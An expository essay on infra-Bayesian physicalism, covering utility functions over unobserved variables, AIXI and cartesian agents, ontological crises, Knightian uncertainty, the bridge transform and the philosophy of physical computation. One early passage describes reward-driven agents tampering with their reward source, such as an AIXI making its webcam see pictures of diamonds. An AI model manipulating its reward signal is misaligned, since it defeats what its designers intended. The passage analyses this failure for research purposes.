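# Infra-Bayesian physicalism, utility functions over hidden variables, and human values

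## What is it to care about things one never observes?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents, which are humans, machines or anything else that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to pursue goals. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alexander Appel published it in 2021. Most earlier theories define an agent's goals in terms of what the agent observes. Theirs defines them in terms of the computations that the physical world carries out, most of which the agent may never observe. The theory can therefore represent a wish that people plainly have, which is for something to be true whether or not they ever find out. It is much less clear whether the theory describes people in other respects, because in its original form it does not allow any outcome to be worse than nothing at all.

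Suppose Ann's old friend Ben, who lives on the other side of the world, has fallen ill. She wants him to recover. She would also like good news, but she would choose a recovery she never hears about over a forged letter reporting one.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Here it assigns 1 if Ben is well and 0 if he is ill. A *loss function* is a utility function with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Ben's health is a *latent variable*, a quantity in Ann's model of the world that she does not observe directly; she observes letters. A *hypothesis* is one complete account of how the world might work, including how Ben's health gives rise to the letters ("the clinic reports honestly", "the clinic sends everyone cheerful letters"). Her *prior* is the set of weights she gives the hypotheses before she has any evidence.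 To maximize expected utility, Ann averages the utilities of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

In 1984 Derek Parfit described a similar case, in which someone meets a gravely ill stranger, strongly wants the stranger to be cured, and never learns that a cure followed. Barrett (2025) observes in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that many people find it hard to believe that the cure makes her own life go better. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends the view that getting what one desires is a benefit only if one is aware of it. This dispute is about welfare. Whether or not the cure benefits her, she wanted it, and a utility function, as the term is used here, represents what someone wants, which may differ from what is good for her.

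### Agents that value their own observations

The standard theory of ideal agents leaves out Ben's health. It describes a *cartesian agent*, which is separate from its environment and connected to it only by the actions it sends out and the observations it takes in. The usual example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a dualist and repeats a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not think the game is simulating him.

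At each step AIXI receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a number, the reward. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the computer programs that could be turning its actions into its percepts. A program *l* bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−*l*), so every extra bit halves the weight. This is Occam's razor turned into arithmetic. As percepts arrive, programs that predicted them badly lose weight to those that predicted them well. AIXI then follows the policy, or rule for acting, that has the highest value

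V = Σ_t Σ_h γ_t · r_t · P(h),

where *h* runs over the possible histories of actions and percepts up to time *t*, P(*h*) is the probability of that history under the policy and the weighted mixture of programs, r_t is the reward at its end, and the discount factors γ_t keep the total finite. No computer could run AIXI, and with a badly chosen prior it may never converge on acting optimally, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. Theorists start from it all the same, because it combines learning, Occam's razor and planning in a single definition.

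Only r_t has value in the formula, and it is part of the percept. Suppose Ann worked this way, scoring a cheerful letter as 1 and a gloomy one as 0. She can pay for a better doctor, which raises Ben's chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.8, or bribe the clinic to write cheerfully whatever happens. If the letters are otherwise honest, her expected reward is 0.8 with the doctor and 1 with the bribe. If she valued Ben's health instead, the doctor would be worth 0.8 and the bribe 0.5.

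De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, raised this objection to reward-driven agents. An agent's builder cares about changes in the environment, but the reward is only a proxy for them, and the agent may manipulate whatever issues the reward. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the same problem for an agent whose task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. An AIXI rewarded for pictures of diamonds would make sure that its webcam received pictures of diamonds.

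*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions over the history of actions and percepts. A history contains Ann's own actions, so an Ann with such a utility function could remember the bribe and give the letters a lower score. She could go further and score each history by the average utility of the worlds compatible with it, u′(*h*) = E[u | *h*]. A cheerful letter from a bribed clinic would then score 0.5, so Ann would no longer want to bribe the clinic.

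Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, rejects this workaround. One reason is that the average mixes different possible worlds. Suppose that two equally weighted hypotheses agree about every letter Ann will ever receive, but Ben is well on one and ill on the other. Every history then scores 0.5. An agent can get the best possible score in a world where Ben is ill, so proving that it learns to score well doesn't prove that it does well in the world it actually inhabits. The workaround also obscures agreement between agents. Ben's brother, who gets phone calls and no letters, may want exactly what Ann wants, but his utility function would be defined on phone calls and hers on letters, and no natural common prior connects the two. Kosoy adds that the simplifying assumptions a workable learning theory needs may be natural for utilities over states of the world but quite unnatural once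 those are translated into utilities over observations. She concludes that a theory should let the utility function depend directly on the unobserved things.

### What the latent variables point to

Then Ben's health itself has to be the input, and it is no longer obvious what that is. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, models a person as an ideal reasoner whose picture of the world is a network of causally linked variables. Nearly all of these variables, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent, meaning that the person infers them. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. The person's utility depends on these inferred things and hardly at all on the light that reaches the eye.

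A person's utility is also a function of the hidden variables' true values, not of the person's estimates of them. In an example from Wentworth's later commentary on the post, someone pays to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque at the last minute, the customer may never know, but they still haven't got what they wanted. The mathematics of expected utility does not require that an agent be able to find out afterwards how well things went.

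The agent also does not need to compute its total utility. If utility is a sum Σ f(X_i) over many variables and a decision affects only X_3, the agent only needs to compare f(X_3) across the options. In this way, a person can value the happiness of people she has never thought about. But anyone trying to infer her values from her behavior would learn nothing about the terms that her choices never affect.

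The post's title refers to a different difficulty, which is that the latent variables belong to the person's model, and that model may be wrong. Wentworth asks how to help someone who values the happiness of ghosts. More generally, he asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in some better model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model. A helper who adopts the person's model will predict badly wherever it is wrong, but a better model may contain nothing for the person's utility function to apply to. Wentworth does not think every case is hopeless. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different science could notice that it can learn about one tree by examining another.

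Ghosts do not exist, so there are none to make happy. That is probably a good enough answer for someone who lights a stick of incense once a year. It is much less satisfactory for someone whose reasons for honesty and hard work all depend on the approval of her dead ancestors, and who would not trust her own first reaction to learning that no ancestors are watching. Her old values do not determine what she should want after she learns this.

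Kosoy, in a review accompanying the post, found the question important though not especially new. Her main complaint was that the person in Wentworth's model does not learn. Real people have something closer to a prior over many models of the world than a single fixed one. This makes it less of a paradox that values can be defined in a mistaken model, but the utility function must now make sense under every hypothesis in the prior.

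### The ontological crisis

Wentworth's problem involves two parties with different models. De Blanc had described the same problem within a single agent. In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of states or objects that a hypothesis uses to describe the world. If an agent's utility function refers to the objects of one ontology and the agent then adopts a better one, the function may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no reference to atoms.

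Thought experiments of this sort tend to use agents with one simple aim, such as making paperclips or diamonds, so that no one can blame the outcome on the vagueness of human values. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital describes a variant of AIXI that only considers hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others, a count that is unambiguous in any such universe.

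When the agent runs in the real universe and sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest classical universe that fits the data contains a vast computer, built from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent will therefore try to maximize the diamonds in the supposed universe outside that computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do to the diamonds here. Its reasoning contains no mistake, even though its behaviour looks deranged. Assigning probability zero to every universe made of quarks has the same effect on behaviour as being indifferent to what happens in such universes.

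Common sense suggests that the agent should have decided that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. No general formula for that step existed when the Arbital article appeared, although de Blanc had already proposed an ad hoc way of translating utilities between models with finitely many states. The translation is difficult partly because it is not purely factual. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People formed the category of "person" around whole human minds, and knowing which parts of a brain a chimpanzee shares with us does not tell us how much to value a creature that has only some of them.

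### Bridge rules and the privileged observer

AIXI in its original form never has an ontological crisis, because the format of its percepts stays the same whatever physics it comes to believe. But the laws of physics describe fields and particles, not camera pixels. To use them as a hypothesis, a cartesian agent such as AIXI must add a *bridge rule*, which translates physical states into its own observations. Even when the physical equations are short and elegant, the bridge rule is, in Kosoy's word, monstrous, because it must specify where one particular device is in the universe and how that device responds to light.

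In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of a podcast on AI research, Kosoy explained to Filan (2022) what goes wrong. Someone throws a towel over an agent's camera, and every pixel goes black. The agent has been using the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds. It must also consider the rival hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, takes a different value.

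Any physicist would reject the rival hypothesis, but a cartesian agent can describe it briefly, because "all the pixels are black" is a very short phrase in the language of pixels. Suppose the extra clause adds ten bits to the description. The rival then starts with 2^(−10), or about a thousandth, of the original's weight, and it keeps that share until the pixels all go black, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. In the language of physics, the same clause has to single out one camera among all the arrangements of matter in the universe and specify which states of its sensor count as black. If that takes a thousand bits, the share is 2^(−1000), which is small enough to ignore. The cartesian agent thus treats events that are simple to describe in terms of its own observations as though they were simple events in nature. Kosoy calls this *cartesian privilege*. The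 same defect prevents such an agent from using theories of its own origin. It describes everything in terms of its own experience, so evolution, or anything else that happened before it existed, has no meaning for it.

A defender of AIXI could reply that the agent has to learn the bridge rule only once. An ideal learner's mistakes grow only in proportion to the length of the hypothesis it has to learn, and even a long bridge rule is short compared with a lifetime of data. That seems right for a learner with unlimited computing power. But learning to act well can take a very long time even when there is little to learn. In Kosoy's example, an agent that must guess an *n*-bit password has only *n* bits to learn, but needs on the order of 2^*n* attempts to find them. The towel hypothesis also causes a different problem, because it leaves an agent seriously unsure about what will happen to the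 world if its lens gets covered.

To fix this, Kosoy and Appel state hypotheses from no one's point of view. The agent then uses an operation called the bridge transform to look for where in the world its own program is running.

### Beliefs for an agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent counting itself as part of the world has to rely on models that fit inside that world. No exact description of the whole world will fit, so the true hypothesis is not among those the agent can entertain. Learning theorists call this setting *non-realizable*. AIXI's designers could set this problem aside, but AIXI also faces it in a world that contains a second AIXI, because its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not.

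Bayesian learning has good guarantees if the prior gives the truth some positive weight. Otherwise, the results vary. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and considers all biases equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the learner gives the next head a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin strictly alternates, the estimate settles at one half, which is tolerable. But suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, then four heads, then eight tails, and so on. After seven flips, the learner has seen five heads and gives another head a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are all tails. The error recurs at the end of every run and takes longer to correct each time.

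Ignorance of one part of the world can also prevent an agent from learning about another. In conversation with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an endless string of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern among the agent's hypotheses, while the odd-numbered bits follow nothing it has thought of. Bayes's rule scores each hypothesis on all the bits together, so a hypothesis that is wrong about the even bits can win because it happens to predict the odd bits better. The agent may then never settle on the correct pattern for the even bits.

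A reader of the 2025 essay doubted that an agent must be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose that an unknown function gives, for any network of points, either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but a single query settles which function it is. For a network of *n* points with every link present, the answer is *n* in the first case and 1 in the second. The reply in the discussion was that this is correct but immaterial, because such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the real universe. This last claim is unproven, but it is hard to imagine what a counterexample would look like.

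Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of belief on which the physicalist theory rests, allows a hypothesis to leave things open. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, with no weights on the members of the set. This kind of uncertainty is called *Knightian uncertainty*. Without weights, the agent can't average over the set, so it judges each policy by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set.

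Suppose Ann knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.2 and 0.6. Carrying an umbrella means a loss of 0.3 whatever the chance of rain, and getting wet means a loss of 1. If she leaves the umbrella at home, her expected loss equals the chance of rain, which is at worst 0.6, so she takes it.

Filan asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't just average over the range. With these numbers it would make no difference, since the midpoint is 0.4 and taking the umbrella is still better. But if the loss from carrying it were 0.5, an agent that averaged would leave it at home (0.4 against 0.5), while one that used the worst-case rule would take it (0.6 against 0.5). Kosoy answered that any average turns the set back into a single distribution, and the old guarantees then apply only if reality matches something in the prior. The worst-case rule gives a weaker guarantee, but its condition is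 easier to meet. As long as the truth lies somewhere in the set, the agent's expected loss will be no higher than the figure it calculated.

That promise matters most when part of the world is cleverer than the agent. In a thought experiment from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a powerful predictor, Omega, picks one of two yes-or-no questions and offers a bet on the answer. A correct reply wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his reply has no influence on the facts, so he finds the odds favourable and bets. But Omega can foresee his replies and always picks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses about 48 cents a round on average (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1). Ingrid's hypothesis is the set of every way Omega's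 choice might depend on the answers. However she bets, she would lose money on average in at least one of these cases, whereas refusing guarantees zero, so she refuses.

Sets of distributions also appear in the theory of AIXI. Some programs in its mixture stop making predictions partway through, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than one. Researchers commonly interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies. In their paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument for that interpretation. They find it just as natural to treat the shortfall as total ignorance of what comes next, which replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions.

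An infra-Bayesian agent can have many hypotheses, each a set of probability distributions, with a prior that puts ordinary weights on them. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses. This answers the objection people usually raise first, that an agent that always prepared for the worst would never cross a road. The objection would be decisive if the agent had only one hypothesis, broad enough to cover everything it is unsure about. Suppose Ann gives a weight of one half to her old hypothesis, that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6, and one half to the hypothesis that the dry season has begun and the chance is at most 0.1. Leaving the umbrella at home now counts as a loss of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, still more than the original 0.3 for carrying it. After a dry week she might put three quarters of the weight on the dry season. The loss then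 falls to 0.225, so she leaves the umbrella at home.

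## How does the theory say which computations the world runs?

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is about both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, whereas Ann's hypotheses about the rain are only about the weather. The agent works out which programs the world is running from how its beliefs connect the physical world to the programs' outputs.

### Programs and physical states

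The theory starts with a finite set *R* of programs and a finite set Σ of outputs they can give. A program may be as small as 7×9 or as large as a simulation of how Ben's brain would respond to a letter from Ann. A *computational universe* assigns one output to each program, and Γ = Σ^R is the set of all computational universes. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which.

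Some programs never halt, so they have no output. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel worried about this at first and then realized it does no harm. Each computational universe can assign such a program an output anyway. Since the program never halts, the agent will never see evidence for or against the assignment.

The physical side of a hypothesis is a finite set Φ of physical states, where a state can be an entire history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, and another in terms of quantum fields.

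The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of *contributions* on Γ×Φ. A contribution gives a weight of zero or more to every pair (*y*, *x*) of a computational universe and a physical state. The weights add up to at most 1, so a contribution is a probability distribution from which some of the probability may be missing. At least one member of Θ must be an ordinary distribution, with weights that add up to exactly 1. Θ must also be closed and convex, which means that it contains its own limits and every weighted average of its members. If it contains a contribution, it must also contain every contribution with equal or smaller weights throughout. As long as losses are never negative, these smaller contributions don't affect the agent's worst case, because removing weight can't raise an expected loss. They are useful for what-if questions. For example, to suppose that a program outputs 0, the agent keeps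 only the contributions that give no weight to any other output.

Suppose Ann types a long multiplication into a calculator. She doesn't know the product or what the display will show, but she believes they will match. Her beliefs about arithmetic and about the display are *entangled*, in Kosoy's term. Kosoy explained to Filan that the agent's prior covers many possible connections between programs and physics, including no connection at all, and evidence narrows them down. Nobody therefore has to give the agent a list of which physical arrangements count as which programs.

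### Manifest facts

The agent represents what the physical world reveals about the programs with a set α of computational universes, a subset of Γ. α contains every assignment of outputs that the world leaves open. If 7×9 is 63 in every member of α, something in the world depends on the product, and the world counts as running that computation. If it is 16 in one member and 42 in another, nothing in the world can depend on which value is correct, so nobody can have worked out the product in their head or on a working calculator, or even laid 63 tiles in seven rows of nine. The facts that hold throughout α are the *manifest facts*.

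A larger α therefore means that fewer facts are manifest. If α is the whole of Γ, the world runs none of the programs under consideration, and if α has a single member, the world runs them all. In the simplest cases in between, α fixes the outputs of some programs and leaves the rest completely open. But α can also hold information that a list of running programs would leave out. For example, α can be {00, 11}, which establishes that two programs have the same output but not whether that output is 0 or 1. Or α can rule out just one of a program's three possible outputs.

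The true computational universe must be one that the world leaves open. Kosoy and Appel write elΓ for the set of pairs (*y*, α) in which *y* belongs to α. This excludes contradictions such as *y* = 01 with α = {00, 11}. For a single program whose possible outputs are 0 and 1, elΓ has four members. The program runs in (0, {0}) and (1, {1}) but not in (0, {0, 1}) or (1, {0, 1}).

α does not specify how many times the world runs a program. Kosoy accepts this consequence and argues for it with the example of an AI running on two servers in separate rooms, which most people would call two copies. Someone moves the servers into the same room, then replaces them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. It is hard to say when the two copies became one. In her view, there was never a number of copies, though the world can still run the same agent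 with different inputs.

### The bridge transform

A hypothesis Θ contains beliefs about *y* and *x* but says nothing explicit about α. The *bridge transform*, Br(Θ), fills this in. It is the set of all contributions θ on triples (*y*, α, *x*) that meet two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which *y* belongs to α.
2. Take any function *s* from Γ to Γ. Replace *y* with *s*(*y*) in every triple, leave α and *x* alone, delete the triples in which *s*(*y*) is not in α, and then ignore α. What remains must belong to Θ.

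In Kosoy and Appel's notation, the second condition is

pr_{Γ×Φ} χ_{elΓ×Φ} (*s* × id)_* θ ∈ Θ for every *s*: Γ → Γ,

where the subscript star moves the weights as *s* directs, χ does the deleting and pr drops α.

The function *s* changes mathematical facts by replacing one computational universe with another. If α contains every computational universe compatible with the physical world, swapping one member for another should make no physical difference, so the agent's hypothesis should also allow the new universe combined with the same physical world. Suppose a calculator shows 63, and a proposed α has one member in which 7×9 is 63 and another in which it is 64. Changing the product from 63 to 64 leaves the display at 63. Ann's hypothesis that the calculator works does not allow that, so the proposed α is too large.

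The transform can also give partial answers. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp on some machine then lights up either red or green. The agent is completely ignorant of the output, so its hypothesis allows every probability for it. It does have definite beliefs about how the lamp depends on the output:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Output 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 |

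Suppose the output is 0 and the agent puts weight on α = {0, 1}, which means that the program isn't running. The first row limits this weight to 0.7 on red and 0.3 on green. If *s* changes the output from 0 to 1, the condition keeps all of this weight, because 1 is also in {0, 1}. The weight now describes a world where the output is 1, so the second row also limits it, to 0.4 on red and 0.6 on green. Together, the two rows allow at most 0.4 on red and 0.3 on green, or 0.7 in total. The remaining 0.3, all on red, must go to α = {0}, which means that the program is running. The second row doesn't limit this part, because the condition deletes it when *s* changes the output to 1, which is not in {0}.

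The missing overlap between the two rows is their *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that if the agent is ignorant in this way about a program with two possible outputs, the highest probability that the program isn't running is 1 minus this distance.

Seven times out of ten, a machine that matches the table could pick a colour at random without running the program, with a 4/7 chance of red. The other three times, it would run the program and show red for 0 and green for 1. With output 0, the probability of red is then 0.7 × 4/7 + 0.3 = 0.7, as in the table. No machine that matches the table could run the program less often than this. If the two rows were identical, the machine might never run the program, and if they had no colour in common, it would have to run it every time.

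An agent can use the same test to find itself in the world, so the hypothesis needs no bridge rule for this. The agent's program takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. In the example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares a world in which its program, given a red room as input, outputs "raise the left hand" with one in which the program outputs "raise the right hand". If the hypothesis makes these worlds physically different, the world is running the agent's program with that input, so the agent can expect to see a red room.

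### What happens with ordinary probabilities

None of this works for an agent with a single probability distribution. Suppose a program has no effect on anything, and a Bayesian thinks its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The natural choice is to put all the weight on α = {0, 1}. If *s* changes every output to 0, all the weight moves to 0, so the output is 0 with probability 1. The second condition then fails, because the Bayesian's hypothesis gives that output a probability of one half.

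The same thing happens whenever the agent puts any weight on an α with more than one member. Some *s* can move that weight onto an output that already has its full share of probability. A full probability distribution can pass the test only if every α in it has a single member, which means the world runs every program. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can avoid this because it can contain every probability for the output, including 1, so it already contains the altered belief.

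An agent that is certain of a program's output can't consider what the world would be like if the output were different, so it can't ask whether the world depends on that output. In Kosoy's view, the answer to whether the universe is running 2+2 is always yes. Assigning a probability of one half to an output is also a definite opinion, and changing the output contradicts it. Whether the world performs a calculation is a meaningful question only if the agent is ignorant enough of that calculation.

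### What Kosoy and Appel prove

Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mostly by its mathematical properties, which they prove for finite sets. The most basic property is that dropping α from Br(Θ) gives back Θ, so the transform never changes what the agent believed about programs and physics. They say the definition did not originally come from the idea of changing outputs without changing physics.

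Several of the other results concern changes of ontology. Suppose that one hypothesis describes a computer screen only as on or off, while a more detailed one also describes the digits on it, which depend on a program's output. The screen is on regardless of that output, so the program may not be running under the coarse hypothesis, but it must be under the detailed one. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, transforming the detailed hypothesis and then discarding detail gives the agent at least as much information about programs as discarding the detail first. The two orders give the same information if the extra detail depends on the programs only through the coarse state. For example, including the result of an unrelated coin toss in the description of the screen adds no information about any program.

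If the agent replaces the physical states in its hypothesis with the sets α that the transform found, and then applies the transform again, its beliefs about computations stay the same. The sets α therefore contain all the information about the programs that the physical states did.

When an agent mixes hypotheses, the result can depend on whether it averages them before or after applying the transform. Suppose that a lamp shows a program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite of the output under another. The program is running under both. But if the agent averages the two hypotheses with equal weights before it applies the transform, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever the output is, so the program no longer has to be running. The agent can prevent this by labelling each physical state with the hypothesis it belongs to. Kosoy and Appel prove that the order then makes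 no difference.

Hypotheses with different ontologies have separate sets of physical states anyway, so the labels come for free. The agent transforms each hypothesis on its own terms, drops Φ, and averages the results using the weights in its prior:

Br(ζ⋉Θ) = Σ_i ζ(*i*) · pr_{elΓ} Br(Θ_i).

Here ζ(*i*) is the prior weight of hypothesis Θ_i, and pr_{elΓ} keeps only the pairs (*y*, α). A hypothesis about tennis balls and one about quantum fields have no physical states in common, but after this step both are beliefs about elΓ. An agent whose values apply to elΓ does not need to redefine them when it changes its theory of physics.

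A reader of the original work asked why the theory needs Φ if the agent drops it in the end. Kosoy replied that the physical descriptions determine the prior, since a hypothesis with a simple physical description should get more weight. She added that it might be possible to reformulate the theory without Φ, though not without the bridge transform. The theory's solution to the problem of ontology is the assertion that facts about computations, and about which of them are manifest, are the correct ontology for values. Kosoy said that Φ isn't what solves this problem. The theorems show that agents can translate their physical beliefs into this ontology, but not that it is the right one for anybody's values.

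Kosoy and Appel also tested the transform on a case with a known answer, an ordinary cartesian environment rewritten as a physicalist hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the world must run the agent's program on exactly the histories that occur. With a suitable loss function, the agent then assigns every policy the same loss as its cartesian counterpart does. The losses no longer match if the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent in situations that never occur. An agent that cares only about its own experiences may then count the simulated ones among them.

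These results make the definition credible, but they don't rule out alternatives. Finding a set of properties that only one transform could satisfy was still listed as future work in 2025.

### Why the original transform never rules a computation out

The calculation with the lamp gave 0.7 as the highest probability that the program isn't running, but it did not give a lowest probability. Br(Θ) also contains contributions in which the program is certainly running, as it does for every program and every hypothesis.

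The second condition explains why. Suppose θ passes the test, and we move some of its weight from a set α to a smaller set that still contains *y*, so that more computations are running. When *s* changes *y*, the new value is more likely to fall outside the smaller set, so the condition deletes more weight and leaves a smaller contribution. Θ contains every contribution smaller than one it already has, so the altered θ passes too. Kosoy and Appel call this property *downward closure*. It means that an agent can be certain that the world is running a given computation, but never that the world isn't running it.

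They want this because a more detailed description of the world may reveal computations that a coarser one missed, as the digits on the screen did. If the coarser description had ruled those computations out, the more detailed one would have contradicted it instead of adding to it. Kosoy told Filan that an agent of this kind can never be sure it has reached the finest level of description. For all it knows, something beneath the quantum fields encodes a great many suffering people.

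This is a serious drawback of the consistency condition, because most people are quite sure that the chair they are sitting on isn't simulating anyone's suffering. The problem gets worse when the agent makes decisions, because it judges policies by the worst case, and because downward closure leads to the monotonicity principle, the original theory's requirement that loss never rises when more computations are running. In 2025 Kosoy devised a second version, the conservative bridge transform, which can rule computations out.

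### Is it an objective fact that the world runs a program?

A physicalist agent is supposed to describe the world without giving itself a special place in it, but Br(Θ) depends on Θ, which is one agent's hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel raise this problem themselves. If a hypothesis takes a mathematical fact for granted, that fact holds in every computational universe the hypothesis allows, so it is manifest whatever the physical world is like. For example, Ann knows that 7×9 = 63, so when she imagines a universe containing only thin gas, that fact is manifest in it. The fact isn't manifest when a child who hasn't learned her times tables imagines the same universe, so on this argument being manifest looks subjective.

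But Ann and her knowledge are part of the physical world. Once she has learned the product, the state of her brain depends on it, so her world records the fact. If the child knows that Ann reasons correctly, the child must agree that 7×9 has a manifest answer in any world where Ann has learned it. Kosoy and Appel conclude that manifest facts may be objective after all, and suggest looking for theorems about when physicalist agents must agree on them. They had not proved any when they published the theory.

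Their second argument seems sound for worlds that contain Ann. A physical state can be a whole history, so she only needs to learn the product at some point in it. The argument doesn't resolve her disagreement with the child about the universe of thin gas. That disagreement may matter little for Ann's decisions, since she can't affect a universe she isn't in. It matters more to anyone who wants two agents to have exactly the same values, because agents with identical loss functions could still evaluate the gas differently.

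Philosophers have had a similar argument about ordinary objects. In 1988 Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. Such an automaton is a list of states with a rule that determines which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. Putnam considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in the same physical condition twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. So he can label its conditions in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the rest B. Under these labels the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method of labelling works for any other automaton, so if implementing the right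 automaton is enough to have a mind, rocks have minds.

Chalmers objects that the labels fit only what happened to the rock that day. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from an A condition to a B condition no matter how it got into the A condition, and a slight change in the weather might have led to a different condition instead. The rock would also have to behave correctly from states of the automaton that never came up during those seven minutes.

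Chalmers then shows that these requirements are easier to meet than they seem. A system that contains a reliable clock, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, implements every automaton without inputs. Adding inputs helps only a little, because a system with a dial and a record of its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs in response to those inputs. He therefore requires the automaton's state to consist of several parts, each located in a different region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the right way. A fake is still possible in principle, but each of its parts must keep a record of all the others. A fake with three parts triples in size at every step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Chalmers concludes that whether a physical system implements a given automaton is an objective matter,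 although he admits that a complete definition should exclude the giant fakes as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* covers a more recent proposal by Anderson and Piccinini (2024), in which a system computes only if its physical states are exactly as informative as their labels. If we label the successive temperatures of a rock warming in the sun 0, 1, 0, 1, you can work out how far the sequence has got from the rock's exact temperature, but not from the label 0 alone. On their account, the rock therefore isn't computing.

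Kosoy and Appel's test is closer to Chalmers's than to Putnam's, since it also depends on what would happen if things were different. If some long calculation had come out differently, Putnam's rock would still have gone through the same states during its seven minutes. Choosing labels for those states does not make the rock depend on the calculation, so the bridge transform gives no reason to think the calculation is running.

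However, the two tests vary different things. Chalmers asks what the rock would do if it were in another physical state, and the laws of physics determine the answer. Kosoy and Appel ask what the world would be like if a program had a different output, although mathematics allows it only one. No physical law covers that case, so the answer comes from the agent's hypothesis. This is why they have to worry about objectivity here and Chalmers does not.

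Their test also applies to the world as a whole, not to particular objects in it, and uses only outputs. Chalmers describes two machines that always output zero, one of which first checks whether its input is prime. He wants a theory of implementation to distinguish them. The bridge transform can't do this using only the programs that output zero, because both programs have the same output. But if *R* also includes a program that outputs whether a given number is prime, the transform can detect that the second machine's inner workings depend on that program's output. How much structure the theory can detect therefore depends on which programs the agent considers.

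Chalmers can also conclude that the rock is definitely not running a simulation of a human mind. A physicalist agent using the original bridge transform has no reason to think the rock is running one, but because of downward closure, it can never rule that out.

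## How is a utility function over hidden states defined?

After the bridge transform, Ann's beliefs are about pairs (*y*, α), where *y* gives the outputs of all the programs and α represents the information about those outputs that the physical world contains. To act on these beliefs, she needs a loss function that is low when Ben is well.

If Ann's utility function defined Ben's health in terms of the physical state, she would face de Blanc's ontological crisis every time she changed her theory of physics, because each hypothesis has its own set Φ of physical states. Kosoy and Appel considered adding to each hypothesis a map from its physical states to one fixed set of states in which values are defined. They rejected this because such a map is another bridge rule.

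Instead, they define the loss on the pairs themselves:

L: elΓ → ℝ.

The set elΓ depends only on which programs the agent considers and what outputs they can have, so L keeps its meaning when the agent's physics changes. Φ helps determine the prior but is not an input to L. The same is true in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which presents her second version of the theory.

The change also makes it easy to compare Ann with Ben's brother, who gets phone calls instead of letters. If both are physicalist agents who consider the same programs, they want the same thing when their loss functions are equal.

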